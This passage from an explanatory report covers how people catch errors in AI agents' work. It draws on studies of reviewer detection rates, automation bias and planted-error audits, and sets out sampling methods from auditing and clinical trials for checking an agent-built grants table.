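The model predicts that each worker will work by hand, delegate without checking, or delegate and check. In its simplest version, workers never mix manual work and delegation, so a small change in a worker's skill or the AI's quality can make the worker switch suddenly. When Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi add a penalty that grows faster as the worker delegates more, the switch becomes gradual, but the other main results remain.

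One of those results is that a better AI can leave the organisation worse off. In the researchers' standard example, the worker is right 75% of the time. A right result gains the worker 8 and the organisation 14, while a wrong one loses them 6 and 12 respectively. The organisation also bears 30% of the worker's costs. Suppose also that doing the task by hand costs the worker 1, that using the AI costs nothing and that the worker checks too poorly for checking to be worthwhile.

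| How the task gets done | Right results | Value to the worker | Value to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 75% | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| By an AI that is right 65% of the time, unchecked | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| By an AI that is right 70% of the time, unchecked | 70% | 3.8 | 6.2 |

The worker prefers to do the task by hand rather than give it to the weaker AI, but delegates it to the better one, which lowers the value to the organisation from 7.2 to 6.2. The worker delegates because the time saved matters more to them than the extra errors, not because they are lazy or mistaken about the AI.

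This loss occurs only while the AI is less accurate than the person it replaces. On data-gathering tasks like those in WideSearch, the best agents now do about as well as one careful person, so delegating these tasks may do no harm even without checks. The risk is greater for tasks that agents still often get wrong, such as finding errors in a large workbook.

The model also predicts that workers who overestimate the AI will delegate too much, and that tight time limits can lead people to delegate without checking. Rewarding visible checking should make this less likely, although how much it helps depends on the worker's skill. The researchers have not tested these predictions on real workers. They only show how to estimate the model's quantities from data, using one clinician's 38 cases as an illustration.

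If the prediction about rewards is right, a charity that praises a volunteer for finishing the table by Friday is encouraging them to skip the checks. The charity could instead make checking the 60 deadlines a separate task, set aside time for it, and ask the volunteer to note the page where they found each date.

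## How well do people find errors when they look?

The cost example for the 60 deadlines assumed that a check finds 80% of the errors. In most experiments people found fewer, even when looking for errors was their only task. For spreadsheets, they find about 60% on average, but the rate varies widely with the kind of error.

### Reviewing the work of an agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three Microsoft Research studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, runs code and shows a record of its steps with screenshots.

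In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task was to collect every tuna appetizer on a recipe site into a CSV file. Participants and the agent together got 5 of 10 attempts wrong, mostly because the agent hadn't scrolled down to the appetizer section. Another task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

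The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers when given a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when given a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% when given a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they "could follow a similar process as it did". But a sensible plan can go wrong in a single step, and a summary of the plan won't show the error. If the charity's agent opens a foundation's website, finds the annual report and copies the total, those steps sound reasonable even if the report is two years old.

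For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the standard display and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using each display for four. People who found an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old, which the researchers don't consider a meaningful difference. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The gap in accuracy came from two correct answers that people rejected with the old display.

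People who missed an error were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 3.6 without it. The researchers suspect this was because of the green check marks, which appeared beside any requirement listed as met in the agent's record, even if it hadn't been met. The samples are small, but the charity has reason to be wary of a display that makes checking feel easier.

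### Spreadsheets with planted errors

For decades, researchers have tested how well people find errors in spreadsheets, usually by planting errors and counting how many the participants find. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that people found 60% of the errors on average across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants.

The table shows four experiments. The first is from *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996), and the second is from *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999). *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) reports the other two, one by Warren Anderson and one by Aurigemma and Panko themselves.

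| Experiment | Who looked | Errors | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galletta and colleagues | 113 business students | 8 planted | About 50% |
| Panko, working alone | 60 students | 8 planted | 63% |
| Panko, in groups of three | The same students | The same 8 | 83% |
| Anderson | 65 people with 6.8 years' experience on average | 15 planted | 37% |
| Aurigemma and Panko | Students, one workbook each | 97 made by other students | 56% |

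Panko's groups found no new errors when they met. They only pooled the errors that members had already found alone, and one group left one out. If three people each found 63% of the errors independently, together they would find 95%. The groups reported only 83%, so the members must often have missed the same errors. A second reviewer therefore helps, but less than if reviewers missed errors independently.

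*Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2006) describes an earlier experiment by Galletta and colleagues in which experience helped little. Accountants found only slightly more errors than other people. Experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than beginners but found almost exactly the same share of the errors.

The kind of error mattered more. Aurigemma and Panko's students found 69% of slips in carrying out a correct plan, such as typing a wrong number, but only 48% of errors in the plan itself. Proofreaders similarly catch about 85% to 95% of misspellings that aren't words, but only about 70% of those that form another real word, such as "love" for "live", according to *Thinking is Bad* (2008). An invented deadline is more like a real-word misspelling, because it is a valid date.

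### Comparing an AI's values with their source

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the charity's task. The researchers showed 2,784 people in the United States tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a value above it for a certain year and category of emissions, supposedly from an AI, and people had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had written the values themselves and modelled the wrong ones on real AI errors.

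People caught 82% of values with wrong digits and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of values that broke a rule for what to count, although the rules were on every screen. There were only ten tables, so each rate depends on at most a few examples.

For the charity, a reviewer may notice most totals from the wrong year but miss many that include promised grants as well as paid ones. Someone who understands the accounts should check what each total includes.

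Reviewers may do worse when the source is longer than one table. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. In the emissions experiment, people with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong values than sceptics did. Sceptics rejected more correct values but were still more accurate overall. This is a correlation, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

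Beck and colleagues also required half the participants to enter the right value whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer values and missed more errors, but raised fewer false alarms, so their accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66% for the others). A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

Everyone in this experiment saw the AI's suggestions, so it can't show how many errors people would have made without them. An experiment with management consultants, described in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), did have a comparison group. The researchers chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that the AI handled badly. Consultants with the AI were faster but 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. Lijo notes that too much trust in the AI would explain this, but so would low stakes,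 since people have little reason to check carefully when a mistake has no consequences for them.

### When errors are rare

People are more likely to miss what they're looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and usually study it by having people search images for a target. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, summarised in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

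People miss rare targets partly because they stop searching sooner. Attention also matters, judging by the title of a study with 60 participants, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026).

Taking a majority vote among several people may not help them find more errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of them on average, and majority votes among seven people missed even more. If each person is more likely to miss a target than to find it, most of the group will usually miss it.

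The charity should therefore follow up every cell that any reviewer marks as wrong. If three reviewers each find 49% of the errors independently, following up only the cells that at least two of them mark would catch about 48% of the errors, while following up every marked cell would catch 87%. The real gain would be smaller because reviewers tend to miss the same errors. The charity would also have more false alarms to look into.

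All this evidence comes from images. Comparing each cell with its source gives a reviewer something definite to do, which may keep attention from drifting. But someone who has just confirmed 99 correct phone numbers could easily approve the hundredth after only a glance.

### Do better agents make reviewers worse?

People probably catch a smaller share of a better agent's errors, because those errors are rarer and harder to find and because people trust the agent more. In the benchmark by Poeltl and colleagues, misread instructions and poor judgment caused most of the stronger agents' failures. These resemble the errors in planning and definitions that people tend to miss.

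The rates from the emissions experiment show how much the mix of error types can affect the share a reviewer finds. If 80% of an agent's errors are wrong digits and 20% break a definition, a reviewer finds about 72% of them. If the proportions are reversed, the same reviewer working just as carefully finds about 41%.

Even so, a more accurate agent can improve the finished table. If an agent gets 10% of cells wrong and the reviewer finds 60% of the errors, 4% of the cells remain wrong. A new agent that gets fewer than 4% of cells wrong would produce a better table even without review. But one that gets 6% wrong could leave the charity with a worse table, because if the reviewer relaxes and finds only 20% of the errors, 4.8% of the cells remain wrong.

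Lijo's model of checking predicts how a sensible reviewer would respond to a better AI. The chance of finding an error rises with checking time along the same kind of curve as in the model by Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi. If *q* is the share of drafts with an error, κ the average time needed to find one, *R* the time to repair it and *c* the time lost if nobody finds it, the best checking time is

*V* = κ × ln(*q* / *q*†), where *q*† = κ / (*c* − *R*)

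Checking isn't worth the time when *q* is below *q*†. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it loses 600 minutes, so *q*† is about 0.85%.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors found | Drafts still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

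When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the reviewer saves eight minutes a draft and the finished work is no more accurate. Spending less time on review is rational for someone who knows the AI's true error rate. A reviewer who believes the rate is a tenth of its true value lets through up to ten times as many errors.

A direct test would give similar people the work of weaker and stronger agents and count the errors they miss. Lijo's own experiment comes close, but its reviewers were AI models. Reviewers told the true error rate let no wrong figures through. Those told a rate one-tenth as high checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs.

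Beck and colleagues, however, made the first three AI values all correct for half their participants and all wrong for the rest, and found no effect on how well people checked the next seven. But three values may be too few to change anyone's opinion of AI, and months of good results could have a stronger effect.

### Measuring a reviewer with planted errors

The charity can measure its own reviewer's detection rate. Suppose a volunteer will check 100 rows (800 cells). Before the check, a colleague changes 20 correct cells to wrong values and keeps a private list of the changes. If the volunteer then finds 16 of the 20 planted errors, the detection rate is 80%.

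The volunteer also finds 31 real errors among the other 780 cells, an observed error rate of 4%. If the volunteer finds real errors as often as planted ones, then

true error rate ≈ observed error rate / detection rate = 4% / 0.80 = 5%

That means the table had about 39 real errors, eight of which are still there. Someone should first check each reported error against the source, so that false alarms don't inflate the count. The colleague must then restore all 20 original values, including the four the volunteer missed.

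Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate. The table shows how the range narrows with more of them.

| Planted errors found | Detection rate (95% range) | True error rate if 4% is observed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% (56% to 94%) | 5% (4.2% to 7.1%) |
| 40 of 50 | 80% (66% to 90%) | 5% (4.4% to 6.0%) |
| 80 of 100 | 80% (71% to 87%) | 5% (4.6% to 5.6%) |

These ranges cover only the uncertainty about the reviewer. The choice of rows adds more.

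The software engineer Harlan Mills proposed this method in 1972 to estimate how many errors remain in a program. It works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. Aurigemma and Panko warn that people tend to plant simple errors, and that the method has worked for easy errors but failed for difficult ones. If the colleague plants only wrong digits while the real errors are mostly errors of definition, the volunteer might find 80% of the wrong digits and 31% of the definition errors. An observed error rate of 4% would then mean a true rate of about 13%.

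Planted errors work best when they are modeled on real errors found in earlier spot checks. The colleague can replace a total with the one from the previous year's report, copy the address of another trust with a similar name, or enter a plausible deadline for a foundation that doesn't publish one. Recording the detection rate for each kind of error also helps, although 20 planted errors are too few to make those separate rates reliable.

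Planting errors may also change how well the volunteer checks, because it raises the share of wrong cells (from 5% to 7.4% in this example) and people find more targets when targets are more common. In experiments by Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter that appeared on 10% of screens. They found it more often, with no increase in false alarms, when the researchers mixed in extra screens that contained the letter and told them afterwards where it was. Another experiment, with two target letters, suggested that the benefit applies mainly to targets like the planted ones.

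Airports already use planted targets for both purposes. Software adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags, notifies screeners when they have found one, and records their results. Screeners whose results fall below a set standard must take more training.

Results elsewhere are mixed. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform for labelling medical images. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the images with feedback showed one than when 20% did, but they also raised more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images was no better than having two people screen each case. The charity should therefore plant errors mainly to measure the detection rate rather than to improve it. The measured rate may be higher than the rate for rows without planted errors.

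### Changes to the task that help

Putting the source beside the value saves time. In the third Microsoft study, links and highlights helped people find errors faster but did not help them find more. A source can also falsely reassure a reviewer who only notes that it exists. The charity should therefore ask the volunteer to read the year, the unit and the foundation's name in the source as well as the number.

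A reviewer can also read the source before seeing the agent's answer. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) saw people anchor on an AI's answer when it came first, so they built a tool for food scientists that shows the evidence before the answer. Some of the six researchers who tried it examined the evidence first, but the study didn't measure whether they caught more errors.

The charity can do this without special software by hiding the agent's column. The volunteer types in the value from the source, and a formula marks every cell where the two values differ. This takes longer per cell, so it suits a small sample or the most important column. Disagreeing with the agent also takes no more work than agreeing, which removes the incentive to accept a doubtful value.

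According to Aurigemma and Panko, software inspection teams limit a session to about two hours and 100 statements of code as standard practice, because people find fewer errors in longer sessions. When they wrote, nobody had established the right limit for spreadsheets. At 20 seconds a cell, the volunteer's 800 cells take nearly four and a half hours, which the charity could split into three sessions on different days.

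If a second volunteer is available, both should check the same rows separately and then combine their lists of errors. Panko's groups found 20 percentage points more of the errors this way than individuals did, and most of the gain came from the errors that were hardest to find.

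## How many rows must be checked by hand?

The number of rows to check depends on how low an error rate the charity wants to establish and how sure it wants to be. The size of the table hardly matters. In the examples here, a volunteer checks whole rows, and a row counts as wrong if any of its eight cells is wrong. At 20 seconds a cell, a row takes 2 minutes and 40 seconds to check.

### A sample without errors

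Suppose a share *p* of the rows is wrong. A row picked at random is right with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* rows picked at random are all right with probability

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 5% of the rows are wrong, the chance that 60 random rows are all correct is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 4.6%. At a higher error rate, the chance is smaller. A reviewer who finds no errors in 60 random rows can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 5% of the rows are wrong.

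To get the limit for other sample sizes, set the probability to 5% and solve for *p*. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Random rows checked, all right | Limit by the rule of three | Exact limit | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 1 h 20 min |
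| 60 | 5% | 4.9% | 2 h 40 min |
| 150 | 2% | 2.0% | 6 h 40 min |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% | 13 h 20 min |

Halving the limit on the error rate doubles the number of rows the volunteer must check. The limit also holds only if the volunteer notices every error in those rows. If they notice only 80% of errors, 60 rows that appear clean support a limit of about 6% instead of 5%. Checking more rows can't reveal a foundation that is missing from the table.

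### Why the size of the table hardly matters

The chance that a randomly drawn row is wrong depends on the share of wrong rows, not on the number of rows. Table size has an effect only because the volunteer never draws the same row twice, which matters only when the sample is a large part of the table.

| Rows in the table | Wrong rows (5%) | Chance that 60 random rows are all right |
|---|---|---|
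| 120 | 6 | 1.4% |
| 1,200 | 60 | 4.3% |
| 12,000 | 600 | 4.6% |
| 120,000 | 6,000 | 4.6% |

A charity with ten times as many grant-makers on its list would need a sample of almost the same size. For a list of 15 receipts, it may as well check them all.

The calculation works only if the checked rows are chosen at random. Suppose the agent began with 300 well-known foundations and got 1% of those rows wrong, then got 7% of the other 900 wrong, for an overall error rate of 5.5%. The first 60 rows would have a 55% chance of containing no errors, compared with 3% for 60 random rows.

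To draw a random sample, the charity can copy the table, add a column of random numbers with the RAND function, paste the numbers back as fixed values, sort by them and take the top 60 rows. The charity should draw the sample after the agent has finished, so that the agent can't treat those rows differently. The volunteer must check every row in the sample, including the one whose source is a 90-page PDF. Swapping it for an easier row would leave out the kind of row where errors are most likely.

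### A range for the error rate

Usually the volunteer finds some errors. Suppose 4 of 100 random rows are wrong. The best single estimate is that 4% of the 1,200 rows, or 48, are wrong, but checking another 100 random rows would probably give a different number. A sample can contain proportionately more or fewer errors than the whole, a possibility that the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard for sampling in audits, calls sampling risk.

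An exact 95% range consists of all the error rates that fit the result reasonably well. Its upper end is the rate at which a sample of 100 would contain four or fewer wrong rows only 2.5% of the time. At its lower end, a sample would contain four or more only 2.5% of the time. The probability of exactly *k* wrong rows in *n* is

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup>

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* rows out of *n*. Adding this up for *k* = 0 to 4 gives 2.5% when *p* is 9.9%. Adding it up for *k* = 4 to 100 gives 2.5% when *p* is 1.1%. The range therefore runs from 1.1% to 9.9%, or from about 13 to 119 wrong rows in the table.

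A spreadsheet can do the calculation. For *x* errors in *n* rows, the lower end is BETA.INV(0.025, *x*, *n* − *x* + 1) and the upper end is BETA.INV(0.975, *x* + 1, *n* − *x*). With no errors, the lower end is zero.

| Rows checked | Wrong rows found | 95% range | Wrong rows in 1,200 | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1.1% to 9.9% | 13 to 119 | 4.4 hours |
| 200 | 8 | 1.7% to 7.7% | 21 to 93 | 8.9 hours |
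| 400 | 16 | 2.3% to 6.4% | 28 to 77 | 17.8 hours |

Checking four times as many rows roughly halves the width of the range. The true ranges are slightly narrower, especially for 400 rows, because that sample is a third of the table. After the first hundred rows or so, the time is often better spent fixing the errors already found.

Often the charity needs only an upper limit, such as the earlier goal that no more than 2% of the contact addresses are wrong. To show this with 95% confidence, it needs a random sample of 149 addresses with no errors, 236 with one error, 313 with two or 386 with three. Checking 149 addresses takes about 50 minutes, since the volunteer looks at only one cell in each row. Showing the same limit for whole rows would take much longer.

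### Accepting or rejecting the table

Factories have long had to judge deliveries of parts without inspecting every part. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains acceptance sampling, in which an inspector checks *n* items and accepts the delivery if no more than *c* are defective. The charity could check 100 random rows and accept the table if at most four are wrong.

Under this rule, the charity may reject a good table (the producer's risk) or accept a bad one (the consumer's risk). According to CQE Academy's *Acceptance Sampling* (2019), a training text for quality engineers, the most common targets are 5% for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's risk. The charity decides what counts as good or bad. The rule's operating characteristic curve, which shows the chance of acceptance at each true error rate, has the following values.

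| Rows that are really wrong | Chance that the charity accepts the table |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.7% |
| 2% | 94.9% |
| 4% | 62.9% |
| 6% | 27.7% |
| 8% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 2.4% |

If the charity considers a 2% error rate good and 8% bad, its rule comes very close to both targets. Between those rates, the decision depends partly on which rows happen to be sampled, so a table accepted with exactly four wrong rows in its sample may still have an error rate above 4%.

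Requiring a perfect sample isn't necessarily safer, because it also rejects many tables with few errors. If the charity accepted only tables with no errors in 60 sampled rows, it would rarely accept a table with 5% of its rows wrong, but it would also reject 45% of tables with only 1% of their rows wrong.

The volunteer can reject a bad table quickly, because checking can stop at the fifth wrong row. If 30% of the rows are wrong, that takes about 17 rows on average. But the charity has to set the limit beforehand and stick to the result. If it drew up to three samples from the same uncorrected table and accepted it as soon as one passed, its chance of accepting a table with an 8% error rate would rise from 9% to about 25%.

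### Errors that share a source

The volunteer may be tempted to save time by picking ten sources at random and checking ten rows from each, since they then have to open only ten documents. If one document has confusing headings, however, most of its rows may be wrong together, and the tenth row from it adds little to what the first nine showed. The effective sample size is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

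where *m* is the number of rows per source and *ρ*, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike rows from the same source are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than other rows, and 1 if each source is either entirely right or entirely wrong.

| *ρ* | What 100 rows from 10 sources are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 independent rows |
| 0.033 | 77 |
| 0.09 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 18 |
| 1 | 10 |

The values 0.033 and 0.09 come from *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017), which used them to plan for similarities between patients treated at the same hospital. The paper had little evidence for these values, and nobody seems to have measured *ρ* for tables built by agents. It could be much higher in those tables, because one misread heading can make every value from a document wrong. Even at 0.09, four wrong rows in 100 would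 give a range of roughly 0.5% to 13%.

Drawing single rows at random from the entire table avoids this problem for the row error rate. But the 800 cells in 100 rows aren't 800 independent observations, since a row filled in from the wrong St John's Trust has several wrong cells at once. A range for the cell error rate would be too narrow if it were calculated as if the cells were independent.

A random sample can also miss every row from a bad source. In the earlier example, one regional directory listed figures for 40 foundations in thousands of pounds, and the agent entered them as pounds. A sample of 60 rows would include none of these foundations about 12% of the time. If the directory covered only 12 foundations, the sample would miss all of them 54% of the time.

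### Sampling by source or difficulty

In stratified sampling, the charity divides the table into groups and draws a random sample from each. This ensures that some rows from every group are checked, and the charity can check more rows where it expects more errors. Suppose the volunteer checks 100 rows in three groups.

| Source | Rows in the table | Rows checked | Wrong | Error rate | Estimated wrong rows |
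|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation's own web page | 700 | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 17.5 |
| PDF report | 300 | 40 | 6 | 15% | 45 |
| Regional directory | 200 | 20 | 1 | 5% | 10 |
| Total | 1,200 | 100 | 8 | | 72.5 |

An estimated 72.5 of the table's 1,200 rows are wrong, or 6%. Dividing the eight wrong rows by the 100 checked would give 8%, which is too high because the volunteer checked a larger share of the PDF rows. The estimate has to weight each group by its share of the table.

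The overall estimate here is only about 9% more precise than one from a simple random sample of the same size. The charity benefits more from learning where the errors probably are. Checking the remaining 260 PDF rows would take about 11.5 hours and find more than half of the estimated errors.

Groups can also follow the order in which the agent worked. SCDM's *Measuring Data Quality* (2024), a guide from a society of clinical data managers, recommends comparing the beginning, middle and end of a trial. For the charity, checking a few rows from each part would show whether the agent became less careful toward the end. The agent's confidence ratings can also define groups, if it rates wrong cells lower than right ones.

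### Sampling in proportion to money

An auditor checking a list of invoices cares more about errors in the large ones, so monetary unit sampling selects single dollars or pounds instead of invoices. *How does monetary unit sampling work* gives the example of accounts worth $300,000 and a sample of 96, which makes the sampling interval $300,000 / 96 = $3,125. The auditor lists the accounts in order, keeps a running total of their value and, at every 3,125th dollar, selects the account that contains it. Any account worth more than the interval is certain to be in the sample.

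Suppose the grants in the charity's table add up to £60 million and the volunteer wants to check 60 totals, so the interval is £1 million. A foundation that gives £2 million is certain to be selected, one that gives £50,000 has a 5% chance, and one that gives £5,000 has a 0.5% chance. If all the selected totals are right, the rule of three applies to pounds instead of rows, and with 95% confidence the table overstates the grants by less than about 5%, or £3 million.

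Real audits need larger samples because auditors expect some errors. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling tutorial*, from a maker of audit software, uses an example with invoices totaling about $46 million. The auditor expects misstatements to total 1% of that amount and wants to detect a total above 3%, which requires a sample of 219 customers.

The method is much weaker at finding amounts that are too low. It assumes that errors are overstatements no larger than the recorded amount, as a National Academies Press report on auditing statistics notes. The directory error understates amounts. A foundation that gave £50,000 appears in the table with £50, so its chance of selection is 1 in 20,000. A foundation listed with £0 has no chance of selection, and AccountingTools' *Monetary unit sampling definition* says auditors test zero and negative balances separately. The charity should also test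 zeros, blanks and suspiciously small totals separately.

### What to do with an error

Correcting only the errors in the sample barely improves the table. If 4 of 100 sampled rows are wrong, about 44 of the 1,100 unchecked rows are probably wrong too. The errors in the sample are more useful for helping to find the others.

Suppose two of the four wrong rows come from the regional directory, one describes the wrong St John's Trust, and one has a misread digit. The volunteer first looks for the cause of each error and then for the rows that share it:

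- For the directory, they check all 40 rows that used it.
- For St John's Trust, they look up every foundation whose name resembles that of another one.
- The misread digit has no cause that other rows obviously share, so they correct it and move on.

ICH, the international body that writes standards for clinical trials, asks for the same sequence when a serious problem is discovered. The organisation running the trial should find the root cause, correct the problem, prevent it from recurring and confirm that the measures worked.

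To confirm this, the charity needs a new random sample from the unchecked rows. All 100 rows in the first sample are now right, but only because the volunteer corrected them. Counting them as clean would suggest an error rate below 3%. Yet two of the original errors had nothing to do with the directory, so about 2% of the unchecked rows may still be wrong. Checking a new sample can also reveal any errors the agent introduced while making the repairs.

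The volunteer can start by checking a random sample of 30 rows, repairing what they find, and repeating this until no new causes of error appear. If a single cause affects 10% of the rows, a sample of this size contains at least one of them 96% of the time. The larger sample, which provides the error rate the charity will rely on, should come last.

### Correcting a total instead of every row

Sometimes the charity needs only a total or an average, such as how much local foundations give in a year. It can then leave most of the wrong values in the table and use a checked sample to correct the result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this approach for data that combine a few careful measurements with many predictions by a machine-learning system. For an average, the formula is

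corrected average = average of all table values + average of (true value − table value) in the checked rows

The second term estimates the table's average error. Suppose the table's 1,200 yearly totals average £50,000, and the true totals in 100 random rows are on average £3,000 higher than the table's. The corrected average is £53,000, and the corrected sum is £63.6 million instead of £60 million.

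The precision depends on how much the differences vary. If their standard deviation is £15,000, the 95% range is plus or minus 1.96 × 15,000 / √100, or about £2,900. The true totals vary much more between foundations, say with a standard deviation of £120,000, so an average of the checked rows alone would be far less precise.

| How the charity gets the average | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
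| From the agent's table alone | £50,000 | Unknown |
| From the 100 checked rows alone | £56,000 | £32,500 to £79,500 |
| From the table with the correction | £53,000 | £50,100 to £55,900 |

The method makes no assumption about how the agent works or how accurate it is, but the sample must be random. If the agent's values are poor, the differences can vary more than the true values, and the correction then makes the estimate worse than one based on the checked rows alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the table values in both terms by a weight λ. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the table. The program calculates the weight from the data.

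The simple range above is also approximate, and it works best when no single error is much larger than the rest. If the agent entered one foundation's £5 million as £5,000, a sample of 100 would probably miss that row, which would make both the estimate and its range too low. The volunteer should therefore check the largest foundations separately.

According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), researchers planning a study end up with samples that are too small if they treat the agent's values as checked. A table with 1,200 values from an agent and 100 checked ones gives less precision than 1,300 checked values. The correction also doesn't identify which cells are wrong, so it doesn't help someone who wants to look up one foundation.

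### How clinical trials gave up checking everything

Clinical trials are the best-documented example of moving from full review to samples. Hospitals copy data from patients' medical records into a trial database, and the company running the trial traditionally sent people to compare the entries with the records. In many trials, this source data verification covered every entry. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that source data verification accounts for 25% to 40% of a trial's cost.

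In guidance announced in FDA (2013), the US Food and Drug Administration began to encourage focusing on the most critical data and processes. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Analysis finds 100% SDV has minimal impact on overall data quality* (2014) quotes the agency as arguing that this was more likely to protect patients than routinely visiting every hospital and verifying all the data.

A year later, *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*, by Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, examined 1,168 trials by 53 companies and other sponsors. Checks of all kinds led to corrections in 3.7% of entries, and source data verification led to corrections in a median of only 1.1%. Most of the authors worked for drug companies, which would save money by checking less, and the other three worked for a company that sells trial software.

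Brosteanu and colleagues provided stronger evidence with a randomised experiment in 11 trials. They assigned 213 hospitals and other sites either to extensive checking, which compared every patient's data with the source, or to risk-adapted checking. In risk-adapted checking, monitors confirmed that every patient existed and had consented, but checked other key data for only 20% of patients, or 50% at sites with noticeable problems. At most sites they also checked one patient's entire record to look for systematic errors.

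Independent auditors examined the records of 1,618 patients without knowing whether each site had used extensive or reduced checking. About the same share of patients had a major problem under both methods, and the researchers calculated that extensive checking could lower that share by 8.2% at most. Reduced checking needed less than half the resources.

However, auditors found major problems for 996 of the 1,618 patients, so neither method kept the trials free of major problems. Brosteanu and colleagues partly blame complicated or unjustified rules in the trial plans, which more checking could not fix. The charity would have the same problem if it never defined "local".

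A more recent case shows what complete checking can cost. The I-SPY COVID trial tested treatments for severe COVID-19 and relied on short daily checklists and central monitoring instead of source data verification. One of its funders later demanded extensive verification. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the verification changed 1,234 of 340,532 data fields (0.36%) but none of the trial's conclusions. It took 61,073 hours and cost $6.1 million, or nearly $5,000 for each changed field.

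The latest version of ICH's guideline for clinical trials says that checks against source records can use samples, and that the sample size may need to change if earlier checks found problems. It took effect in the European Union in July 2025, according to *Final ICH E6(R3) Guideline on GCP released*, and the FDA adopted it that September, according to *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked* (Galio, 2026). The share of trials with at least one risk-based element had already risen from just under half in 2019 to more than three quarters in 2022, according to surveys by a trade association of research companies, reported in *Risk-Based Quality Management* (Stansbury, Branco and colleagues, 2024).

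Hamidi and colleagues object that nobody has established how many errors source data verification misses. They reviewed 28 articles and found only relative comparisons, such as errors that one method caught and another missed. A low correction rate could therefore mean that the data were good or that the checkers overlooked errors. *Quantifying Data Quality for Clinical Trials Using Electronic Data Capture* reports an average of 976 errors per 10,000 fields in 42 articles that compared databases with source records, which is some reason to worry. Most of those databases were patient registries, which may be less carefully kept than trials.

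The evidence in favour of reduced checking is also limited. *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, a 2021 Cochrane review, found only eight suitable studies. It reported moderate-certainty evidence that risk-based monitoring is no worse than extensive visits at preventing major problems. In one of the studies, however, monitors who visited hospitals found major problems for 6.4% of patients, compared with 3.8% where there were no visits. Less checking can therefore miss major problems, although none of those missed seriously affected patients' safety or the trial's results.

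Visits may also uncover events that the hospital never entered. Sheetz and colleagues found that hospitals added 7.5% of all reported side effects to the database within a day of a visit, and 11.8% within a week, though some of these additions probably had other causes.

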